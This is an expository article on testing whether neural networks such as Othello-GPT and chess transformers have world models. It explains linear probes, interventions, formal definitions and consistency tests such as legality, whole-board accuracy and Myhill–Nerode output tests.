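# Internal consistency of decoded world states as evidence of world models

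## World states, probes and what counts as a world model

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation whose structure matches that of some domain and which the network uses to produce its output. The domain may be a board game, a street map or the situation in a story. Researchers can often recover features of such domains accurately from a network's internal activity, usually one at a time, such as what is on a given square or how far north a city lies. The separate readings may still be inconsistent under the rules of the domain, and the network may not use them. Both questions bear on a dispute about what networks learn when they are trained to predict.

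### From a sequence to activations

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how they work. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a game, moves. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in that context. The network then uses the final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

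Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The weights are fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they differ from one sequence to the next.

A simple example of a world is a strip of three cells with one counter on it. The counter starts in cell 1, and each move shifts it one cell left (L) or right (R) without leaving the strip. A game is then a string such as R R L L R. Suppose someone trains a small transformer only on millions of these strings. The strings contain no reference to cells or a counter, but there is still a world state after every move, meaning the full situation at that moment. After R R L, for example, the counter is in cell 2. The transformer's activations may or may not contain something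 that corresponds to that fact.

### What a probe shows, and what an intervention adds

A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a feature of the world state from the activations. For the strip, one could train three probes, one per cell, each predicting "occupied" or "empty", and then test them on games not used in training. Together, the three predictions form the decoded state.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can do more computation of its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why this is a problem in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, using the example of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello. If Othello-GPT's activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough nonlinear probe could work out the board from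 the moves even though Othello-GPT had not. Researchers therefore trust linear probes more.

Even if a linear probe decodes information perfectly from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. This might be possible with the right apparatus, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

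An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probes decode. It edits the activations during a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. On the strip, one could wait until the counter is in cell 1, where only R is legal, and change the activations until the probes place it in cell 3. If the network relies on that information, the probability should move from R to L. Ablation is a blunter method that removes part of the activity to see whether the output gets worse. Because networks spread information over many overlapping patterns, removing activity in one place also disturbs much other information.

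Interventions can also help locate the cause of a network's mistakes. Suppose the network predicts R when the counter is in cell 3, where that move is illegal. If the probes decode cell 2, and correcting the activations to cell 3 stops the network from predicting R, that is decent evidence that the network represented the wrong position and used it to predict the move. If the probes already decode cell 3, the fault probably lies between the position and the move. Millière and Buckner describe this test for grammatical number in language models, and they treat the capacity to be wrong about something as part of what it takes to represent it.

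### Tracking the world or learning its regularities

Say the strip network almost never predicts an illegal move. It may be keeping track of the counter. Or it may have learned a collection of heuristics: many local rules, each usually right, with no single compact procedure behind them. Such rules can be better than one would expect. Whatever the last move was, its reverse is legal, since the counter can always go back to the cell it just left. A network that had learned only to reverse the last move would never break a rule of this game, and yet nothing inside it need differ between cell 2 and cell 3. (Its probabilities would show the gap. In cell 2 both moves are legal and it would offer one.)

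The same dispute arises over language models, where the stakes are larger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network which learns to predict text accurately "is learning a world model" (quoted by Mitchell in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe but do not accept the opposing view, that the models do at enormous scale what older programs did by counting how often one word follows another. They point out that the task a network trains on does not determine how the network performs it. They also cite grokking, in which some networks first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, then after much further training improve sharply on the new ones while their internal complexity falls. This suggests that something more compact replaces the memorised cases. It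 is good evidence that training can have this result, but little evidence about whether it has done so in any particular network.

Correct predictions are not enough to show that a network has a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that produces every correct next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the move sequence in a table. It would be odd to say that the table models the game, so the paper defines world models by what is inside a network. Incorrect predictions are also ambiguous. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that a network that produces incoherent routes through a city might contain an incoherent map, or might contain a good map and lose track of its position on it.

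### A match of structure, and its use

Well before transformers existed, philosophers of mind worked on the related question of when one thing represents another by resembling it. The resemblance is structural, meaning that the relations among a set of internal states mirror the relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The internal relations need not be spatial, as long as they preserve the pattern of the external ones.

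Matches of this kind are far too easy to find. Nicholas Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match helps fix what a system represents only if the system uses it, and so only if the system can use it. In his example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and some ordering of their hues surely mirrors some ordering in the person's surroundings. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so this match doesn't help fix what the brain represents.

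Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits use into two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, a requirement that the neurons' colours fail. Second, the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. For example, distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances in its neural activity, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how it catches flies.

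Sensitivity can be tested in language models, and Williams takes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as a sign of how. They extracted the vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it during runs about other countries. The model then tended to produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is messier than these examples suggest, but a relation between vectors does seem to drive some answers.

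Success is harder to interpret than failure. For example, a model's activations for colour words modestly reflect the similarities between the colours. This could be because the activations reflect how people use colour words, and that usage reflects the colours. The model might then use only the match between its activations and word usage. Games largely avoid this problem because the moves themselves are the domain, the rules are exact, and the experimenter knows the true state at every step. This partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from games.

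Beckmann and colleagues apply the same two conditions, structure and use, to a transformer trained on taxi routes. A network can meet one condition without the other. Earlier work found that language models can build a representation of new material from the prompt alone. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the models can then use that representation. As the title indicates, they often struggle to.

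### A formal definition

Li and colleagues turn these ideas into equations. There is a world W, which the network never meets directly. An observation function α turns the world into an input, and the network turns the input into an output. Cut the network at some layer: f₁ is everything from the input up to the activations there, and f₂ is everything from those activations to the output. A world model is then a space M together with two functions into it. One, φ, simplifies the world. The other, g, reads the activations. The two routes have to agree for every state of the world w:

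g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For the strip, α gives the list of moves, φ gives the counter's cell, and g is a probe. The equation requires the probe to give the counter's true cell after every game.

This alone is too easy to satisfy, because one could pick any g and define φ to match. Li and colleagues therefore restrict both functions to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Often g must be linear and φ must be something a person can readily describe. They also add conditions to exclude other trivial cases, and the strip is a good example of why these are needed.

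They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. On the strip, such a function exists, because the cell number is one plus the number of R's minus the number of L's. A linear probe that finds the counter in the activations has therefore found something already present in the data. Language has the same problem, since counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital. As a further check, one can replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does as well on that.

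A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. The three-cell strip fails this test too. Only R is legal in cell 1 and only L in cell 3, so if both moves are equally common in cell 2, the cell number is one plus twice the probability of L. A network that does this task well therefore almost has to encode the position. On a five-cell strip, the three middle cells all allow both moves, so the output no longer determines the position, though adding up the moves still does.

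Neither condition requires f₂ to use M. The activations might contain a world model in one part while the rest of the network uses a different part. Li and colleagues therefore also require a world model to be *causal*. In the strong version, M alone determines the output, which they think is possible for synthetic tasks but unlikely for something like ChatGPT. In the weaker version, M determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one, although the neuron does not determine the next character.

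This definition is deliberately modest. It covers states but not how actions change them, so a network could satisfy it without being able to work out where a move would lead. It also allows a world model to be local, holding only for some inputs, which the three authors suspect is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose model. Among other proposals, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) criticizes the lack of a precise definition and starts from latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the data.

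### Why consistency seems to matter

The parts of a real state constrain one another. Exactly one cell of the strip is occupied, so if the counter is in cell 1, cells 2 and 3 are empty. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, but only three of these are legal states, meaning states that the rules allow. If the activations carry the counter's position as a single quantity and all three probes draw on it, their answers should be consistent. If the network has instead learned one set of cues about cell 1 and an unrelated set about cell 3, the probes could report both cells as occupied. An impossible board therefore looks like a sign that the probes' answers come from unrelated cues.

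Under the exact definition by Li and colleagues, the decoded state is always consistent, because it equals the true state and true states are legal. No real network satisfies this equality exactly, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, which doesn't guarantee consistency. Each probe can be right nearly always while the boards they jointly describe are impossible more often than one would guess from the individual scores. Millière and Buckner leave open whether a world model has to be globally coherent, in the sense of respecting the constraints of its domain as a whole. If it does, scoring probes one at a time won't show whether a network has one.

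### Heuristics that add up to a state

A network that relies on heuristics may also have a world model. The strip is an example. After an odd number of moves, the counter is always in cell 2. After a nonzero even number, it is in cell 3 if the last move was R and in cell 1 if it was L. These are local rules about the string of moves and don't refer to the strip, but together they always give the exact position. If a network computed the position this way and then used it to choose legal moves, it would be strange to deny that it represents the position just because it used these rules.

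How a network arrives at a state is a separate question from whether it has a state to use. Heuristics can contribute to a representation of the board, or they can map past moves directly to the next move without one. Only the direct mapping is an alternative to a world model in the sense of structure and use. Mitchell also wants a world model to be abstract and easy to put to new uses, and she doubts that a large set of rules for one Othello board would carry over to a ten-by-ten board. That demand is fair, but it concerns how widely a representation applies. She also thinks that people probably rely on a mixture of abstract models and heuristics.

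Most networks may well combine a world model with brittle rules. Li and colleagues allow that the world model can explain part of a network's behaviour while the rules explain the rest. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends on how compactly an internal model captures the regularities of its target and how widely its predictions hold. He thinks current networks often have a real but "fractured" understanding, spread over fragments that are each reliable locally. Beckmann and colleagues would rather study a network's separate capacities to represent an environment, keep track of its place in it and choose what to do than ask whether the network has a world model.

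Two rules are enough for a board of three cells, and they never conflict. A network trained on a larger game may rely on hundreds of rules, some of which contradict each other in particular positions, so one has to measure whether their combined output is a possible board.

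## How consistency is tested and what a pass or failure shows

Researchers can test whether a decoded state is consistent with the true state, the rules, the state decoded one move earlier, or the move the network predicts next. These tests often give different results for the same network, and a good score on any one can have causes that have little to do with a world model.

### Five tests

Suppose the world state has n variables, such as the 64 squares of an Othello board. After t moves, the true state is sₜ, the decoded state is ŝₜ, and the network's most probable next move is mₜ. R is the set of legal states, T(s, a) is the state reached under the rules by playing move a in state s, and V(s) is the set of legal moves in s. The score on each test is the share of cases that meet its condition.

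| Test | Condition | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy per variable | ŝₜ,ᵢ = sₜ,ᵢ | Variable i is right |
| Whole-state accuracy | ŝₜ = sₜ | Every variable is right at once |
| Legality | ŝₜ ∈ R | The rules allow the decoded state |
| Transition consistency | ŝₜ₊₁ = T(ŝₜ, aₜ₊₁) | The new decoded state follows from the old one |
| Agreement with the output | mₜ ∈ V(ŝₜ) | The predicted move is legal in the decoded state |

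The tests are ordered only roughly by strength. Wherever the decoded states are all correct, they pass the legality and transition tests automatically, because true states are legal and follow from one another. Those two tests therefore add information only about the states that the probes get wrong. A decoded state can easily be legal and still be incorrect.

Transition consistency is very hard to maintain over a full game, because if the probes decode the starting position correctly and every later step is consistent, every later state must be correct too. Any later error therefore breaks consistency at least once, and the boards decoded after it show whether the error carries forward. Suppose the probes give one disc the wrong colour after move 20. If the later boards are what the rules would produce from that mistaken board, the error has carried forward and consistency breaks only at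 move 20. If the error is gone after move 21, it has not carried forward and consistency breaks at both moves.

A long run of decoded boards that stay consistent from move to move would suggest that the network keeps a board and updates it, but the absence of such a run is weak evidence. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to update a board move by move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game has up to 60 moves. The network has to work out much of the board afresh at each move, so there is no particular reason to expect an error to persist.

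T is undefined at steps where the real move is illegal on the decoded board, so the score also depends on whether the tester counts those steps as failures or leaves them out.

### From one square to a whole board

For the last layer they tested, Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy per square of 98.3% with a nonlinear probe and 99.5% with a linear one. Both sound nearly perfect. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of fully correct boards would be the accuracy per square multiplied by itself 64 times:

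0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33

0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

A decoder that usually gets every square right would thus be about one percentage point more accurate per square than one that usually gets at least one square wrong.

Without the assumption that errors are independent, accuracy per square only limits whole-state accuracy to a range. At 98.3% per square, the average board has 1.09 wrong squares. Whole-state accuracy is zero if every board has at least one wrong square, and 98.3% if the errors all fall on boards that are wrong on every square. In general, with n variables and accuracy p per variable, whole-state accuracy is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that number is negative. At 99.5% per square, the range is 68% to 99.5%.

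Nanda and colleagues checked whole boards to find out whether Othello-GPT computes the board state before it computes its moves. They plot the result but give no overall figure. The share of positions in which no layer yields a fully correct board grows towards the end of the game.

For chess, *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) reports both the share of individual labels that are correct and the share of positions with every label correct. Its networks are trained to output the position after every move, so these scores measure state prediction without probes, but the arithmetic is the same. Each position has 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for things like castling rights and move counters. On human games, a small transformer got 95.83% of the labels right and 26.69% of the positions entirely right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 4%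 of the positions right. A much larger transformer, tested 400 to 420 half-moves into games of random legal moves, got 96.04% of the labels right but only 0.04% of the positions, compared with about 5% if its errors had been independent.

So whole-state accuracies can differ by a factor of more than 600 even when accuracy per label is nearly the same. When some positions are much harder than others, as late ones usually are, errors concentrate in those positions, which raises whole-state accuracy. Even one label that is wrong almost every time lowers it, such as a move counter that has gone beyond any value in the training data. Neither effect has much to do with whether the decoded labels are consistent with each other.

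Scores fall further when they are measured over entire games. A mid-sized transformer that got 99.45% of labels and 74.44% of positions right in human games got only 11.91% of entire games right. Scores also depend on the kind of game. The largest transformer got 99.96% of positions right in human games, 97.38% in random games cut to the same lengths, and 72.93% in full-length random games. Walker and Lyons take this as a sign that a model can score highly on familiar games despite a poor grasp of the rules. Some of the drop from 97.38% to 72.93% must come from length alone, since random games run much longer than the human games used for training.

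Whole-state scores are also used outside board games. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) counts a described situation as correct only if every proposition about it is correct.

### What makes a board impossible

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Several constraints follow:

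- The number of discs is four plus the number of moves played, since the game starts with four discs and none ever leaves the board.
- The four centre squares are never empty.
- The discs form one connected group.
- The disc just placed touches one of its own colour. More exactly, it ends a straight line of at least three, made up of the new disc, whatever it flipped and the disc at the far end.

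In a legal chess position, each side has one king and at most eight pawns, and no pawn is on the first or last rank. The player who has just moved can't have left their own king in check.

Checks like these catch many impossible boards but not all. A board can pass every check and still be unreachable from the starting position, and showing that it is unreachable may require searching backwards through possible games. The checks are especially weak in Othello, where the probes can get the colour of one disc wrong, far from the last move, without breaking any of the constraints above. A decoder could therefore have a near-perfect legality score in Othello and still get colours wrong quite often.

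Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used a check of this sort when choosing boards to write into Othello-GPT. They recoloured or removed a disc and required that the resulting board have no disconnected islands of discs. Recolouring a disc can never create an island, so the check only restricts removals. A board that passes after a removal still has one disc too few for the number of moves played. This did not harm their experiment, which tested whether the model's moves follow the edit, but it shows how much a claim of legality depends on which rules one checks.

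Satisfying some of the constraints is also little evidence that a network has learned the rules. An Othello transcript names the square played at each move, and a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Anyone can therefore find the occupied squares by listing the moves and adding the four in the centre, without knowing that discs change colour. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does something similar. Its first attention step copies information about which squares have been played into later positions, and a probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% just before this step to 98.9% just after. Occupancy is therefore not a *learned* world model in the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

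Only the colours of the discs test whether a network follows the rules of Othello. On average, a little over half the squares are occupied during a game, so if all the errors at 99.5% accuracy concern colours, accuracy on occupied squares is about 99.1%. In chess, pieces also leave squares, so whether a square is occupied usually depends on whether the last move to mention it started or ended there. This shortcut misses the rook in castling and the pawn captured en passant. It also doesn't identify the piece on a square, which requires following that piece through the game.

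Empty squares also raise a probe's average accuracy in chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained one of their chess networks on 500,000 random games and fitted a probe to it. The probe classified 84% of all squares correctly, but only 60% of the squares that held a piece or where it predicted one.

### Errors that hang together

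A limited search found no study that reports what share of decoded states are legal. The nearest work, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), is about moves. It divides the rules of Othello into three classes (play on an empty square, trap an opposing disc, move in turn) and shows that probes can distinguish legal moves from the different kinds of illegal ones. A network could pass that test even if the board decoded from it were impossible.

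A legality figure would in any case be hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If 95% of decoded boards are legal, this may only mean that most of them are correct. A useful baseline keeps the number of errors and scatters them. For every decoded board with k wrong squares, one takes the true board, picks k squares at random and gives each a wrong label. The comparison is then

excess legality = share of wrong decoded boards that are legal − share of scattered boards that are legal

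In a hypothetical example, the probes place a knight one square from its true position. Two squares are wrong, but the board still follows the rules that each side has one king and no pawn stands on an end rank. Suppose instead that the two errors fall on random squares, with all wrong labels equally likely. On most squares, the wrong label is a king one time in six, and on the end ranks it is a king or a pawn one time in three. An error on a king's own square removes that king. With both kings on end ranks, about 60% of the boards with random errors still satisfy the king and pawn rules. If the probes' errors are mostly displaced pieces, nearly all their wrong boards will satisfy these rules.

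Random labels make this baseline too easy to beat. Pawns never stand on e1, so a probe trained on that square will hardly ever report one there. The rule that pawns can't stand on the first or last rank applies to one square at a time, so 64 unrelated probes can all obey it. The same is true of the rule that the four centre squares in Othello are never empty. Whether a board has exactly one white king depends on all 64 squares together, which makes it a much better test. A fairer baseline would take each square's errors from other boards at the same stage of the game, which would keep the square's usual mistakes and remove only the connection between squares.

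If decoded boards were legal more often than this stricter baseline predicts, that would show that errors on different squares tend to occur together. This would be expected if several probes read from a single record of where the knight is. It would also be expected if the model used a local rule about moves, since misapplying the rule to "knight from g1 to f3" would make both squares wrong. The excess is evidence that something in the activations links the squares, but it doesn't show how compact that something is.

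In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar baseline for maps reconstructed from a network's outputs. They corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate to test whether occasional errors in routes from an accurate map would make the reconstructed map look as bad as the network's. They did not, so such errors alone could not explain the network's map. The same comparison could be made for decoded boards.

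### Checking the decoded state against the next move

Agreement between the decoded board and the predicted move is also easy to overrate. A decoded board with one wrong square usually allows most of the same moves as the true board, so a network whose predictions didn't depend on the decoded board would still agree with it most of the time. The informative cases are moves that are legal on only one of the two boards. If the network predicts moves legal only on the decoded board, its mistakes match the decoded state. If it predicts moves legal only on the true board, the probe is probably misreading the network, or the moves come from another part of the network.

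Balogh and Jelasity provoked chess networks into making illegal moves and checked whether those moves were legal on the decoded board. For some networks, they rarely were. Even when an illegal move is legal on the decoded board, a difficult position might have caused the errors in the board and the move separately, and only an intervention can rule this out.

### Passing without a world model

A probe that output the starting position every time would always produce a legal chess board, and early in a game that board would be mostly right. No real probe is that crude, but pieces that haven't moved can still raise a probe's score substantially. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reconstructs boards from the first layer of a chess network, where linear probes find very little about the board. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the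 share of reported pieces that are right with the share of actual pieces that are found. It is 0.01 if pieces still on their starting squares don't count and 0.52 if they do. Much of an early board can be guessed from how far the game has progressed, which the network can infer from a token's place in the transcript.

Consistency can also come from the decoder rather than the network. Choosing the most probable legal board from the outputs of 64 probes would score 100% on legality whatever the network contained. Building each board by applying the rules to the previous one would likewise guarantee perfect transition consistency. Even a decoder with no built-in rules can add structure. Lee and colleagues' decoder learns a vector for each square and a vector for each colour, and combines them to read the board. For Othello-GPT, squares close together on the board had similar vectors. To see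 how much of this came from the decoder, they retrained it on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its colour. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% for artificial activations made from random boards. Both controls reached 99% accuracy on their own boards, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them from Othello-GPT.

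Training can have a similar effect. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks together with the probe, which pushed the networks to make the board readable. For networks trained on ten million random games, this raised accuracy per square from about 96% to nearly 100%, but the networks hardly became better at avoiding illegal moves. The joint training had put the board there, and the networks seem to have chosen their moves largely by other means.

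A model can encode whether a board is legal without using that information. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in which a probe on the activations perfectly separates legal from unreachable boards at every layer. Part of the difference is the number of pieces on the board. The models still propose moves on the unreachable boards, which is unsurprising because their training never required them to reject a board.

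Finally, a decoded board can be legal but wrong. If the board decoded from a chess network has the white queen on d2 when it is actually on d3, the position may be possible, but for most purposes it isn't useful. Legality is best reported together with whole-state accuracy, so that readers can see how many of the legal boards are correct.

### Failing with one

Probe errors can make decoded boards inconsistent even when the network's representation is accurate. If Othello-GPT represented every board correctly and each linear probe misread its square at random in 0.5% of cases, 27% of the decoded boards would contain an error, and some of those would be impossible. Training the probes on more games, or reading a different layer, should then reduce the number of impossible boards. If impossible boards remain after every reasonable improvement, it becomes more plausible that they come from the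 network.

Decoded boards often fail a consistency test because of the labels the probes were trained to predict. Nanda and colleagues got 74.4% accuracy from linear probes that labelled discs as black or white, and 99.5% from probes on the same layer that labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's. If errors were independent, the black-and-white probes would almost never have produced a fully correct board. A researcher who tried only those probes might have concluded that the network had no coherent board that a linear probe could read.

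When a probe reads the activations can also cause errors. In ordinary chess notation, a move such as Nf3 takes several characters, and partway through it the knight has no definite position. A probe that reads the activations at the "f" might mix squares from before the move with squares from after it. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* avoids this by reading the board only at the full stops in the game record.

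A network can also fail a consistency test when its uncertainty is coherent. In the three-cell strip, for example, the activations might express a 40% chance that the counter is in cell 1 and a 30% chance for each of the other cells. Each probe picks the more probable answer for its cell, which is "empty" every time. The decoded strip therefore has no counter, which is impossible, even though the probabilities are consistent and add up to one. Reading out the probabilities or decoding all the cells jointly would avoid this false failure. But a joint decoder can impose the rules itself, which may cause false passes.

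Nanda and colleagues recount that earlier researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to encode boards that no legal game could reach, and that the network then predicted moves that were legal on those boards. An illegal decoded state therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a representation of the board or fails to use it. The network may represent the squares independently enough that they can be set to combinations that never occur in play.

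### Testing the outputs instead

Researchers can also test without probes whether a network behaves as if it kept track of the state, usually by checking whether its next move is legal. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gives a network the moves of a game so far and the starting square of the next move, then checks whether the piece on that square could move to the square the network predicts. In its example, a bishop on f1 has five possible destinations, and any of them counts as correct, whether or not it was the move played.

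Vafa and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every state and move. Invalid moves lead to a rejecting state with no way out. The three-cell strip is an automaton with three ordinary states, and Othello is a very large one. Let L(q) be the set of valid continuations, of any length, from state q. After a history h, let Lᵐ(h) be the set of continuations the network accepts, meaning those in which it gives every move more than some minimum probability.

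If a network gets the set of valid next moves exactly right after every possible history, it also gets every longer continuation right and has recovered the automaton. Getting next moves nearly right guarantees neither. A version of Connect-4 with seven columns and n rows illustrates this. Players drop discs until the board is full, and nobody wins. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless the column is full.

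Consider a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven. It has no information about the board at all. Its moves are all legal unless some column is full, and since each column can hold anywhere from 0 to n discs, the share of states with no full column is

(n / (n + 1))⁷

With 1,000 rows this is 99.3%, so Vafa and colleagues say the program succeeds in over 99% of states. With the usual six rows it would be 34%, so the example needs a tall board. A legality score of 99% can therefore mean either that a network tracks the state very well or that the state rarely matters for the next move.

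The remedy is to look more than one move ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, in an automaton with no redundant states, any two different states can be told apart by some continuation that is valid from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long. On the five-cell strip, no single move separates cell 2 from cell 3, but LL does, since it is valid from cell 3 and runs off the strip from cell 2. Vafa and colleagues find that telling one pair of Connect-4 boards apart takes at least four moves, and that about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid from both.

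The Myhill–Nerode boundary of two states, B(q₁, q₂), is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁, invalid from q₂, and valid from both until the final move. LL belongs to the boundary of cells 3 and 2. The network has a boundary as well, Bᵐ(h₁, h₂), made up of the continuations that it accepts after history h₁ and rejects after h₂, again with the difference appearing only at the last move. Comparing the two boundaries gives two scores:

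precision = share of Bᵐ(h₁, h₂) that is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂

recall = share of B(q₁, q₂) that the network accepts after h₁ and rejects after h₂

The sequence compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state, so no continuation should separate them. A pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise, and compression precision is the average score over many pairs. The sequence distinction test uses pairs of histories that lead to different states. Distinction precision is the share of continuations in the network's boundary that actually separate the two histories, and distinction recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the network's boundary includes.

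Compression precision and distinction recall have to be read together, because a model can score well on one and badly on the other. The blind Connect-4 program accepts every move after every history, so its compression precision is perfect and its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every history as a separate state could score well on distinction and poorly on compression.

Vafa and colleagues sample continuations because nobody can list them all. To test compression, they let the network generate 30 continuations after one history and check whether it accepts every move in them after the other history. A single rejection counts as failure. A larger sample could only turn up more failures, so the score is an upper bound. The score also depends heavily on the length of the continuations. One of their networks, trained on taxi routes, scored 100% with continuations of one move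 and 50% with full-length ones.

The minimum probability, usually 1%, is the weakest part of the method. Balogh and Jelasity object that it is arbitrary, and they test soundness directly by searching for valid games after which the network's top choice is illegal. The threshold is especially a problem for networks trained on games between people. These networks learn to give legal but bad moves a low probability, and how low may reasonably depend on the history, because two openings can lead to the same position but suggest players of very different strength. With a 1% threshold, a network that gives a blunder a probability of 2% after one opening and 0.5% after the other fails the compression test, although it may have represented the same correct board both times and only adjusted for the players' likely strength. This matters less for networks trained on random moves, because the history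 contains no information about the players' strength.

The same approach can be applied to language models by prompting them. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seatings still possible after the statements so far. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one seating. Its compression precision was 0.21, which means that for most pairs of statement sets that left the same seatings possible, it accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its distinction recall was 0.56. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can solve such puzzles without keeping a consistent record of what is still possible.

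Output tests give limited evidence about what is inside a network, whether it passes or fails. A large enough lookup table could pass all of them. A failure could mean that the network's internal state was wrong, or that the state was good but the network used it badly. Which of these happened is the main dispute about the Manhattan taxi routes.

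## Othello: decoding the board and editing it

Much of the evidence about decoded boards comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, decoded the board from its activations, and then edited those activations to represent a different board to see whether the predicted moves would change with it.

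### Training on move lists

Othello begins with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc, and trapped discs change colour. A player who can't trap any misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. A disc can change colour many times in a game, which makes the board hard to follow from a list of moves.

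Othello-GPT's only input is the list of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each token starts out as a random vector, so nothing in the initial vectors indicates that C4 is next to C5. The tokens also don't indicate who moved. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between experts. The results below are for the random-game version unless noted.

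When games are played at random, the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves and gives none to the others, so the network's most probable moves can be read as its list of legal moves. On new games, the most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on expert games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

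Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Some of the test boards may have come up in its training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the test games' move sequences had not.

### Reading the board

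Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. The training penalises each wrong square separately, regardless of whether the 64 answers make a possible board. After the seventh of the eight layers, nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of a network with random weights. The error fell steadily from 11.3% after the first layer until the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last, perhaps because the activations there are mostly used to predict the next move. For the version of the network trained on expert games, the error never fell below 9.4%.

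An error of 26.2% is surprisingly low for an untrained network, since always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Random weights preserve some information about the input, so a probe can still recover something about which moves the players made. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. Linear probes for black, white and empty got 74.5% of squares right, which is worse than this baseline, so they provide no evidence that the network keeps track of colour changes.

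The nonlinear probes did much better. But such probes can do some of the computation themselves, so in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda called the evidence from them suggestive but far from conclusive.

Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt with linear probes that label each square mine, yours or empty from the perspective of the player about to move. The probes' accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest point they tested and reached 99.6% in the later layers. Guessing the most common label for each square at each stage of the game gets 61.8%.

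The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. This is an exclusive-or, which no linear function can compute from those two facts. The network also needs only "mine" and "yours", not the absolute colours, because a legal move traps the other player's discs, whichever colour they are.

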